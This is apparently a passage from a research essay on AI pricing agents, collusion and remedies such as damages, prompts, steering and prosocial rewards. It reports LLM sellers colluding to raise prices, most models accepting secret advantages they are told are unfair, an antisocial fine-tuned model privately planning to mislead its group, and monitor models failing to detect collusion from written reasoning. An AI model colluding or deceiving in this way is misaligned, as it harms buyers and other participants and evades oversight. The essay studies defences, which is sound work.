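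The last column in the table is calculated from the formula above, assuming both sellers always charged the average price. If prices varied, buyers would have been somewhat better off than that column shows.

| Instruction | Average price | Profit of each seller | Approximate consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 1.669 | 27.4 | 53.6 |
| Maximize profit by colluding | 1.782 | 29.5 | 43.9 |
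| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 24.4 | 34.6 |
| The same, with a description of how cartels work | 2.068 | 22.4 | 23.1 |
| Maximize demand for the user's product | 1.839 | 22.7 | 39.3 |
| Minimize the average market price | 1.318 | 15.0 | 86.3 |
| Minimize the user's profit | 1.284 | 1.8 | 89.6 |
| *Selfish competition, for comparison* | 1.473 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| *Monopoly, for comparison* | 1.925 | 33.8 | 32.7 |

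Telling the small model to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.669 to 1.900. If both sellers had charged 1.900 steadily, each would have earned about 33.7. They earned only 24.4 each, so their prices must have varied widely. The instruction seems to have disrupted the model's pricing rather than helped it collude.

Sellers that also received a description of how cartels work earned 22.4 each, almost exactly the competitive profit. An authority that checked only profits would have found nothing wrong, although the average price was above the monopoly level and buyers had only about a third of the surplus they would get under competition. Low profits don't show that buyers are benefiting from competition, because sellers can also earn little by pricing badly.

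The same instruction worked on a stronger model. Two copies of GPT-5.4 charged 1.554 when told to maximize profit, and 1.474, almost exactly the competitive price, when also told to avoid collusion. The lower price raised consumer surplus from about 64 to 71. But a seller can avoid collusion without caring about buyers. A seller that gave equal weight to everyone's gains would charge 1.00, the cost of production, and consumer surplus would be 117.6.

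Of all these prompts, the one to minimize the average market price came closest to asking the sellers to protect buyers. It brought the price below the competitive level, but the small model still charged 32% more than cost, even though it had been told to make low prices its top priority. In a single round, an otherwise selfish seller would choose the same price if it valued consumer surplus about a third as much as its own profit.

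The business setting may have caused some of this reluctance. When the researchers replaced the words "price" and "profit" with letters and asked the sellers to minimize the letter that stood for price, the sellers chose 0.994, just below cost. But removing the words didn't help the sellers maximize the letter that stood for profit. When asked to do that, they chose an average price of 2.829 and earned only 7.2.

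The results under the instruction to maximize demand give more support to the idea that high prices can be habit or error. Cutting the price is the obvious way to sell more, yet each seller sold about 36 units per round under this instruction, compared with about 44 when told to maximize profit. A seller that charges 1.839 when told to sell as much as possible is probably not trying to spare its rival or avoid a price war.

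The low-price instruction also worked when there was no competitor. A single seller charged 1.340 under it, compared with 2.138 when told to maximize profit. The researchers did not try the instruction with three sellers or a different price scale, and they tested GPT-5.4 only with prompts about profit and collusion. It is therefore unclear how well a newer model would follow the instruction, or whether it would in an unfamiliar market.

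They did test whether a different method carried over to other settings. They compared the small model's internal activity at 50 moments that led to more collusion with its activity at 50 moments that led to less. Pushing the activity toward the less collusive pattern while the model reasoned lowered the average price to 1.494, close to the competitive level. The method also affected prices with three sellers and in most models from another family, Qwen3. When all prices were about ten times as high, it still affected profits, but its relationship with price was no longer statistically significant.

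One of the Qwen3 results again shows why outcomes for buyers should be measured separately from profit. With this method, the sellers based on Qwen3-14B earned almost exactly the competitive profit, but their average price was 1.569, at which consumer surplus is about 9 lower than at the competitive price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* therefore proposes that models should have to show both sensible pricing near the competitive level and no excess profit before companies can use them in markets.

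Reading the model's reasoning would not be a good substitute for measuring prices. The researchers pushed the small model from nearly competitive to highly collusive behavior and had another copy of the model judge its written reasoning. The copy's estimate of the probability that the seller was colluding stayed between 32% and 35%. Six other models did no better at detecting the change.

### Told that an advantage is unfair

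None of these pricing prompts said that high prices would hurt anyone. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether telling models about unfairness makes them turn down a chance to collude. The study used two four-player games. In one, players bluff about their cards and challenge each other's claims. In the other, they collect apples and clean a shared river so that more apples will grow.

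The researchers offered a player either a private channel for talking to one partner or secret strategic hints that it would share with one partner. They explicitly told the player that the advantage was secret and unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both kinds of help at least 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 often accepted while acknowledging in its explanation that the advantage was unfair.

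The help harmed the other players. In the bluffing game, small open models with a private channel agreed not to challenge their partners. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. In the river game, the excluded players' scores almost stopped growing.

The two models that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted the same help when the offer still described it as private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair. Newer models showed a similar pattern.

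| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

These models could presumably have worked out from the neutral offer that a private channel would disadvantage the other players, but most held back only when told this explicitly. An ordinary pricing prompt resembles the neutral offer because it doesn't mention who pays for a high price. Telling a pricing agent about the harm to buyers might therefore change its behavior. The evidence is indirect, however, because a cartel harms customers, whereas the players harmed in these games were competitors with the same goals and choices as the models.

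When the researchers removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the private channel. DeepSeek-R1 accepted both the hints and the channel less often. A company that tells its pricing agent to put profit above everything else may weaken any concern for others the agent would otherwise show.

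Models can also refuse for reasons other than fairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down strategic help even when told that every player could have it. Claude Sonnet 5 refused neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one described as unable to see the decision. If a company tested its pricing agent with an openly unfair deal and the agent refused, the company would learn little about how the agent would respond to a deal described in friendlier words.

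### Making sellers pay for the harm

An authority can also use a penalty to change the seller's earnings without changing its instructions. The effect depends on whether the penalty grows with the harm to buyers.

In the numerical market from the earlier sections, a cartel earns Q(12 − Q), which is highest at 6 units. Suppose the sellers expect to pay a fixed fine of 3 per round whenever they collude. Subtracting 3 doesn't change which output is best, so the markup stays at 6 and buyers pay as much as before. If the expected fine were above 4, it would exceed the sellers' gain from colluding, and they would do better to compete.

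Suppose instead that the sellers expect to pay a share d of the overcharge, which is the part of the markup above the competitive level of 4, multiplied by the number of units sold. At markups above that level, they maximize

Q(12 − Q) − dQ(8 − Q), which is highest at Q = (6 − 4d)/(1 − d).

With d = 0.25, they make 6.67 units and the markup falls from 6 to 5.33. Raising d to 0.5 increases output to 8 units and brings the markup back to 4. Two colluding sellers would also choose 8 units if together they valued consumer surplus half as much as their joint profit.

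Damages work like concern for buyers because a small price rise costs buyers that amount on every unit they still buy, and damages make sellers pay a share of that cost. But damages don't cover the loss to people who stop buying because of the higher price. They also fall to zero once the price drops to the competitive level, so they give sellers no reason to cut prices further, whereas concern for buyers would.

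Garra tested damages of this kind on DeepSeek-V3.1. Each round, a program subtracted an expected penalty from each seller's profit. The penalty grew with the seller's past overcharges and with the chance of detection, which was higher when prices had been high for some time or were rising. Without any intervention, the average price under the prompt that leads to higher prices was 1.73. If both sellers had kept charging that price, the penalty would have been about 47% of the overcharge. At the monopoly price, it would have been about 99%. The sellers didn't know the formula and saw only their reduced profits.

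Garra also tested a prompt warning that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. Another version added a third seller that chose random prices close to the competitive level for two sellers. The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds of seven runs.

| Intervention | Prompt that leads to higher prices | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 |
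| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 1.453 |
| Damages that grow with the overcharge | 1.508 | 1.432 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 |

Under the prompt that leads to higher prices, the average price was 1.508 with damages and 1.582 with the warning, so damages brought it closer to 1.473. With only seven runs of each version, that difference may be chance. The third seller had the largest effect and brought prices below 1.389, the competitive level for the two model sellers in that version, but an authority cannot easily add a competitor to a real market.

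Garra did not test fixed fines. The case against them comes from a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, on which Garra based the damages. In that model, fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, while larger damages and a greater chance of detection both lower it.

Fines chosen by another language model were less effective. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a "warden" model could fine the sellers and was told to keep prices low while fining them as little as possible. Its fines took about 4.2% of their profits, but the average price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641. With three sellers, the price was higher with the warden than without it. Garra's damages took a similar share of profits, 4.7% near the end of the runs under the prompt that leads to higher prices, and under that prompt the price was much lower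 with damages than without them. The two experiments used different models and prompts, but the comparison suggests that how closely a penalty follows the overcharge may matter more than how much money it takes.

Garra could calculate the competitive price from a known demand formula, but an authority charging such damages in a real market would have to estimate it. If the estimate were too high, sellers could overcharge up to the estimate without paying damages.

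## Prosocial rewards for learning agents and whom they leave out

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and repeats those that bring the most reward. Many developers have added terms to the reward that depend on other agents' payoffs, which researchers call prosocial reward shaping. These rewards were developed in games about shared resources, where they worked well. In a market where the agents are all sellers, the same rewards can raise prices because they leave out the buyers.

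### Three reward formulas

Under a team reward, n agents who earn r₁ to rₙ each receive

Rᵢ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n.

An agent with this reward gets paid for what others do, so it may struggle to learn which of its own actions helped, or may learn to let the others do the work. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, raised this objection and proposed a different reward. They adapted Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to games in which agents earn rewards at different times:

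uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

The sums run over all the other agents. Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less. Without this smoothing, an agent would be penalized for envy or guilt every time it picked an apple a moment before or after another agent.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, based a reward on social value orientation. Each agent compares an actual angle with a target:

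Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − actual angle|,

where the actual angle is arctan(average reward of the others / own reward) and w sets the strength of the preference. The angle is 45 degrees when the agent earns as much as the others do on average, and it approaches 90 degrees when the others earn nearly everything. This differs from putting a fixed weight λ on others' payoffs. An agent with a 45-degree target wants equal rewards, and a group whose members all earn equally little meets that target as well as a rich one.

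### What the rewards achieved

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents on two games in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean up waste. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and not at all once a patch is empty. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

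Guilt (β), a dislike of being ahead, solved the problem in Cleanup. When all five agents in a group had this preference, two of them consistently cleaned. Envy (α), a dislike of being behind, worked better in Harvest, where a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many. But the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines. Guilt worked without fines, but selfish agents could exploit guilty ones, so most of the group had to share the preference.

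McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on similar games. Populations with targets of 0, 45 and 90 degrees earned total rewards of about 588, 666 and 1,553 in their version of Harvest, and about −10, 1 and 564 in Cleanup. The 90-degree populations divided the rewards very unequally, because most agents did the selfless work while a few collected the apples. Populations with mixed targets averaging 75 degrees earned less in Harvest (1,168) than the 90-degree populations but far more in Cleanup (1,939), and they shared the rewards more evenly.

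More recent work has mainly compared these methods across more games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on nine games. In one method, reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. This puts a fixed weight λ on each of the others' rewards. Every game needed some exchange for good results, but the best amount varied. Groups in Clean Up did best at λ = 0.5, perhaps because a full team reward made it harder for agents to learn from their own actions.

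The apples and the river affected nobody outside the group, so the sum of the agents' rewards was also total welfare, and these gains increased it.

### The same rewards with buyers outside the game

The table compares some of Guo and colleagues' results with the running example, in which two sellers choose quantities and exchange rewards in the same proportions.

| Weight on each other agent's reward | Coins: return | Clean Up: return | Harvest (open): return | Market: joint profit | Market: consumer surplus | Market: total welfare |
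|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 0 | 67 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 93 | 1,260 | 70 | 34.1 | 27.3 | 61.3 |
| 0.5 | 162 | 1,780 | 283 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| 0.75 | 163 | 1,310 | 393 | 35.8 | 20.5 | 56.3 |
| 1 (team reward) | 164 | 970 | 420 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

A researcher who measured only the agents' returns would count the market as another success. Guo and colleagues look for the smallest weight that achieves at least 95% of the best return. In the market, that rule would select a weight of 0.5, although at that weight buyers have lost far more than sellers have gained. A full team reward leads to the monopoly outcome if the team includes only the sellers, and to a price equal to cost if it also includes the buyers.

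Social value orientation has a similar effect. Suppose both sellers have a 45-degree target and lose about 0.31 units of reward for each degree away from it. In a single round, they can sustain any markup from 2.7 to 6, so they can reach the monopoly price without any threat. With the same penalty, two sellers with a 90-degree target can also reach the monopoly price, because each limits output to avoid earning too much relative to the other.

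Envy can make collusion easier to sustain because it makes a low price a credible punishment. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. Two sellers with that much envy and no guilt would never charge more than selfish sellers in a single round, and their markup could be as low as 0.92. If they agree on the monopoly price and threaten to switch permanently to a markup of 0.92, a seller who cheats gains 2.25 once and then loses 12.9 in every later round. The critical discount factor falls from 0.53 for selfish sellers to 0.15.

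In a market, an envious agent punishes a seller for selling more than its share, which keeps the price up. The envious agent in Harvest did much the same when it fined agents who took more than their share of the apples, which left more apples for everyone.

### A fishery with no customers

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used language models in a similar setting. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented news articles, papers and forum threads about why people use AI. In one set of documents most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. Unlike the methods above, this training gave the models no reward for helping anyone and instead changed what they had read about people.

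Groups of five models fished in a lake that held 100 tons of fish. The stock left after each month's catch doubled, up to 100 tons, so the group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Each model's task was to maximize its own long-term income, and the models could talk between catches.

| Group | Runs in which the stock lasted 12 months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
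| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial models | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Four original models and one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original models and one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

The prosocial models did much better than the antisocial ones but worse than the models with no such training. Some of that shortfall may be a side effect of fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned models sometimes answered in the wrong format even after extra training to prevent it. The clearest result is the damage done by a single antisocial model, which took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each. In every run, it privately planned to mislead the group.

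Kumar and colleagues measured the stock, the catches and the conversations, but not the effect on people who eat fish. Those people would also want the lake to survive, so up to a point their interests match those of the fishers. But if the price of a ton were 80 minus the total monthly catch, and fishing cost nothing, the group would earn most by catching 40 tons a month, although the lake could supply 50. Cutting the catch from 50 to 40 would raise the group's monthly income from 1,500 to 1,600 and lower consumer surplus from 1,250 to 800. Fishers who cared only about each other would want to limit the catch both to save the lake and to raise the price.

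The antisocial model's behavior could even help buyers in such a market, because a seller that promises to limit its sales and then sells more is cheating on a cartel.

### Adding consumer surplus to the reward

The most direct remedy is to put buyers' gains into each seller's reward. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trains competing pricing agents with consumer surplus in their own rewards. The nearest studies differ in who has the concern or what it is for:

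- In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), a platform learns which sellers to show to customers, with consumer surplus as its reward. The sellers still learn to maximize profit. One rule the platform learned rewards undercutting by showing only the cheaper seller at certain prices.
- Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, trained a pricing agent on a mix of revenue and equality between groups of customers.
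- *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (2024) models firms that value both profit and fairness between two groups of consumers.

Fairness between customers is a different goal from low prices. A monopolist that charged every group the same high price could be perfectly fair in this sense.

We therefore have to rely on theory instead of evidence. Consumer surplus is hard to measure in practice because it depends on what buyers would have been willing to pay, which sellers don't observe. But the reward requires only the change in surplus when the price changes, which sellers can approximate well from sales data. If demand is a straight line, buyers gain the price cut multiplied by the average of the quantities sold before and after it. When the markup falls from 6 to 4, sales rise from 6 to 8 units, so buyers gain 2 × 7 = 14, which matches the earlier figures.

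When sellers choose quantities, the agent also has to count its rival's customers, because one seller's extra output lowers the price they pay too. If each seller values everyone's gains equally but has records only of its own customers, it counts all of its rival's loss but only half of the buyers' gain. The markup is then 4, the same as for selfish sellers, instead of the zero it would be if each seller counted all buyers.

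Other errors in the estimate have similar effects. The next table shows the markup when two sellers underestimate or overestimate consumer surplus.

| Measured consumer surplus, as a share of the true amount | Markup if sellers value everyone equally (λ = θ = 1) | Markup if sellers ignore rivals and give consumers half weight (λ = 0, θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 125% | −4 | −1.71 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
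| 75% | 2.4 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 5.14 | 3.27 |
| 0% | 6 | 4 |

If the sellers ignore each other's profits, an underestimate only reduces the benefit to buyers, and the price never rises above what selfish sellers would charge. If they value everyone equally, an estimate below half the true amount leaves buyers worse off than they would be with selfish sellers. This danger grows with the number of sellers. The middle column is the same for any number, but ten selfish sellers would have a markup of only 1.09, so an underestimate of more than 10% makes the prosocial reward worse for buyers than no such reward.

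That is a strong reason to leave rivals' profits out of the reward. But sellers that ignore those profits may price below cost, especially if there are many sellers.

A correct estimate may not help if price doesn't affect how much people buy. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) includes such a market, in which total welfare was the same in every case and prices only affected how it was divided. Consumers' share ranged from nothing to 96%. A reward that gave equal weight to profit and consumer surplus would be the same at every price buyers would accept, so it would give the agents no reason to choose a low price. The designer would have to give consumer surplus more weight than profit to encourage low prices.

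Few firms are likely to want such an agent. *Sales Policies for a Virtual Assistant* (2020) models an assistant that ranks and prices products for a seller. In this model, an assistant that maximizes either total surplus or consumer surplus sets every price at cost, and the seller's expected profit is zero. A firm could accept that only if it earned money another way, for example through a membership fee.

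In the earlier market for differentiated products, a seller that values everyone equally earns 20.6 against a selfish rival, compared with 32 if it were selfish too. The rival's profit also falls, from 32 to 23.5. A rival with fixed costs of 25 would therefore eventually leave the market, even though both sellers make a profit before fixed costs.

Buyers would then depend on the remaining firm keeping the same reward. In the quantity market, a seller that prices at cost gives up the 16 per round it could earn by competing selfishly. If its rival left and the firm then switched to a profit-maximizing agent, it would earn 36 per round, 20 more than under competition. An owner with no concern for consumers could therefore use an agent rewarded for benefiting them as the first stage of a predatory strategy. A competition authority that welcomed such agents would need some control over later changes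 to their rewards.

### Adding simulated buyers

Developers could instead put buyers into the training environment as agents. This makes no difference if the buyers only decide whether to purchase at the going price and the sellers' rewards ignore them, because such buyers are equivalent to a demand curve.

If the rewards include the buyers, the number of buyers can matter. Suppose each seller puts half of the total weight on its own profit and divides the other half equally among all the other agents, as in reward exchange. Suppose also that total demand is the same however many buyers there are.

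- With two sellers and no buyers, each seller values its rival's profit as much as its own, and the markup is 6.
- With one buyer, the markup falls to 2.4.
- With ten buyers, it is 3.75.
- With a hundred buyers, it is 3.97, almost the selfish level.

With more buyers, each one gets less weight and a smaller share of the surplus, so consumers as a group have less influence on the reward. A team reward avoids this because it weighs everyone equally, however many there are, but it would be harder to learn from with a hundred agents than with two.

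Simulated buyers also don't remove the need to estimate demand, because someone has to decide how much each buyer values the product. If simulated buyers value it less than real customers do, the agents learn from too small a consumer surplus, with the consequences described above. The method also doesn't make the agents more attractive to a firm, since a low price reduces the firm's profit by the same amount however the agent learned to charge it.

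Simulated buyers may be more useful if they can act. In one test in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), six language-model sellers chose between high and low quality, and six language-model buyers, who could read public reviews, chose whom to buy from. With the best-performing model, 99% of sellers mostly chose high quality. The sellers did not need to care about buyers, because a bad reputation lost them future sales. This works when buyers can punish one seller by going to another. If every seller charges the same high price, a buyer's only alternative is to buy nothing, which hurts the buyer too.

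### Rewarding only profit, with a rule against coordination

A developer could also leave concern for others out of the reward and forbid the agents to coordinate. Firms would gladly use agents that pursue profit, and the agents would have no reason to sell at a loss except to drive out a competitor. The developer would not need to estimate consumer surplus to calculate the reward.

Selfish learning agents can still reach high prices on their own. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained pairs of pricing agents that saw only market prices and their own profits. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of the simulations they had learned punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), however, simple independent learners ended up almost exactly at the competitive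 outcome in both a quantity duopoly (2.95 units, against a predicted 3) and a price duopoly.

The rule therefore has to do more than keep agents from talking or seeing each other's profits. One option is to penalize high prices during training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues in which learning agents set prices for competing platforms. The agents lost reward when they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. Such a penalty protects buyers without measuring their surplus, but it needs a benchmark. The market average could drift upward if all the sellers raised prices together, although this evidently didn't sustain collusion in these simulations.

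Another option is to make retaliation harder to learn. CURB, a method from *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), divides each agent's past actions into cooperative and defecting ones. In price competition, for example, it classes a price below the recent median as a defection. CURB targets the threat of a price war, so it would do little about agents that avoid undercutting each other because they value each other's profits. It makes more sense alongside a selfish reward than a prosocial one.

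Idowu and colleagues warn that strong penalties could also discourage useful cooperation. The same agents might need to share a delivery network or agree on a technical standard, and it is hard to write a rule that separates these arrangements from collusion.

### Different dispositions for different settings

The last remedy is to train an agent to cooperate when everyone affected is taking part and to compete when cooperation would harm someone else. This would suit firms because the agent would pursue profit in markets. It would also avoid the losses that could drive out rivals.

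The agent would have to recognize whether it was in a market or sharing a resource. Mistaking a market for a shared resource is equivalent to estimating consumer surplus at zero and valuing rivals' profits in full, which leads to the monopoly price. Some settings are both, like the fishery with customers, where the agent would have to cooperate over the fish stock and compete on price.

Evidence is mixed on whether training can separate concern for rivals from concern for total welfare. Kumar and colleagues trained models only on text about people who use AI, but the training also changed how the models dealt with other AI agents and with a shared lake. Lu and colleagues trained models only on two-player dilemmas, and the prices the models charged differed too. However, Kumar and colleagues' antisocial models did distinguish between people and devices. In a game where they could send up to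 $10 to a partner who might return some of it, they sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others and $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

A model that can distinguish people from devices may be able to learn to distinguish fellow players from outsiders. But it would need training in games where outsiders lose money, and the standard games have no such outsiders.

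### Warnings from researchers who study cooperation

Edward Hughes, Kevin McKee and Joel Leibo worked on both the inequity-averse and the social value orientation rewards. They also co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues, 2020), which warns that agents that are better at cooperating could harm people outside the cooperating group and undermine forms of competition that benefit society. Inequity aversion, one of the cooperative dispositions that Hammond and colleagues list, could likewise prevent conflict in one setting and support collusion in another.

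The most recent of these warnings concerns agents with no prosocial training. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. Without help, the models got only 7% of the way from the payoff when everyone defects to the payoff when everyone cooperates. They got 80% of the way when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on their actions, and 70% when they could hand their decisions to a mediator. Tewolde and colleagues caution that cooperation may be undesirable if the agents disregard others' interests, giving collusion as an example.

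They prove that contracts and mediators can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. In the running example, both sellers prefer the monopoly outcome to selfish competition, so the theorem applies to the cartel as well as the fishery. A pricing service would be a mediator if both sellers delegated their decisions to it.

Tewolde and colleagues also doubt that prosocial prompts and fine-tuning are reliable, because developers and users have to want them and competition tends to favor agents that pursue their own gain. This is especially a problem when the concern is for buyers, since it costs a firm money. Concern for rivals can survive more easily because sellers who share it earn more than selfish ones.

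There is still a good case for prosocial training. Frick's simulations show that selfish rewards don't reliably protect buyers, and such rewards can be disastrous where agents share a resource. Giving sellers a team reward instead of selfish ones lowers total welfare in the running example by 16%, while switching from a team reward to selfish ones in Clean Up lowers the group's return from 970 to zero. Researchers chose Clean Up because selfish agents do badly in it, so the comparison overstates the harm selfishness usually does, but many real problems, from fishing to traffic, have the same structure.

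Developers could also use the existing games to teach agents about outsiders. For example, they could add a village downstream of the river in Clean Up, so that the agents' cleaning washes waste into its water. They could train some agents on a team reward that includes the village and others on a team reward that leaves it out, then have both groups set prices in a market with buyers. Guo and colleagues' software runs a billion steps of a simple game in less than three hours, so the test would take little computing time.
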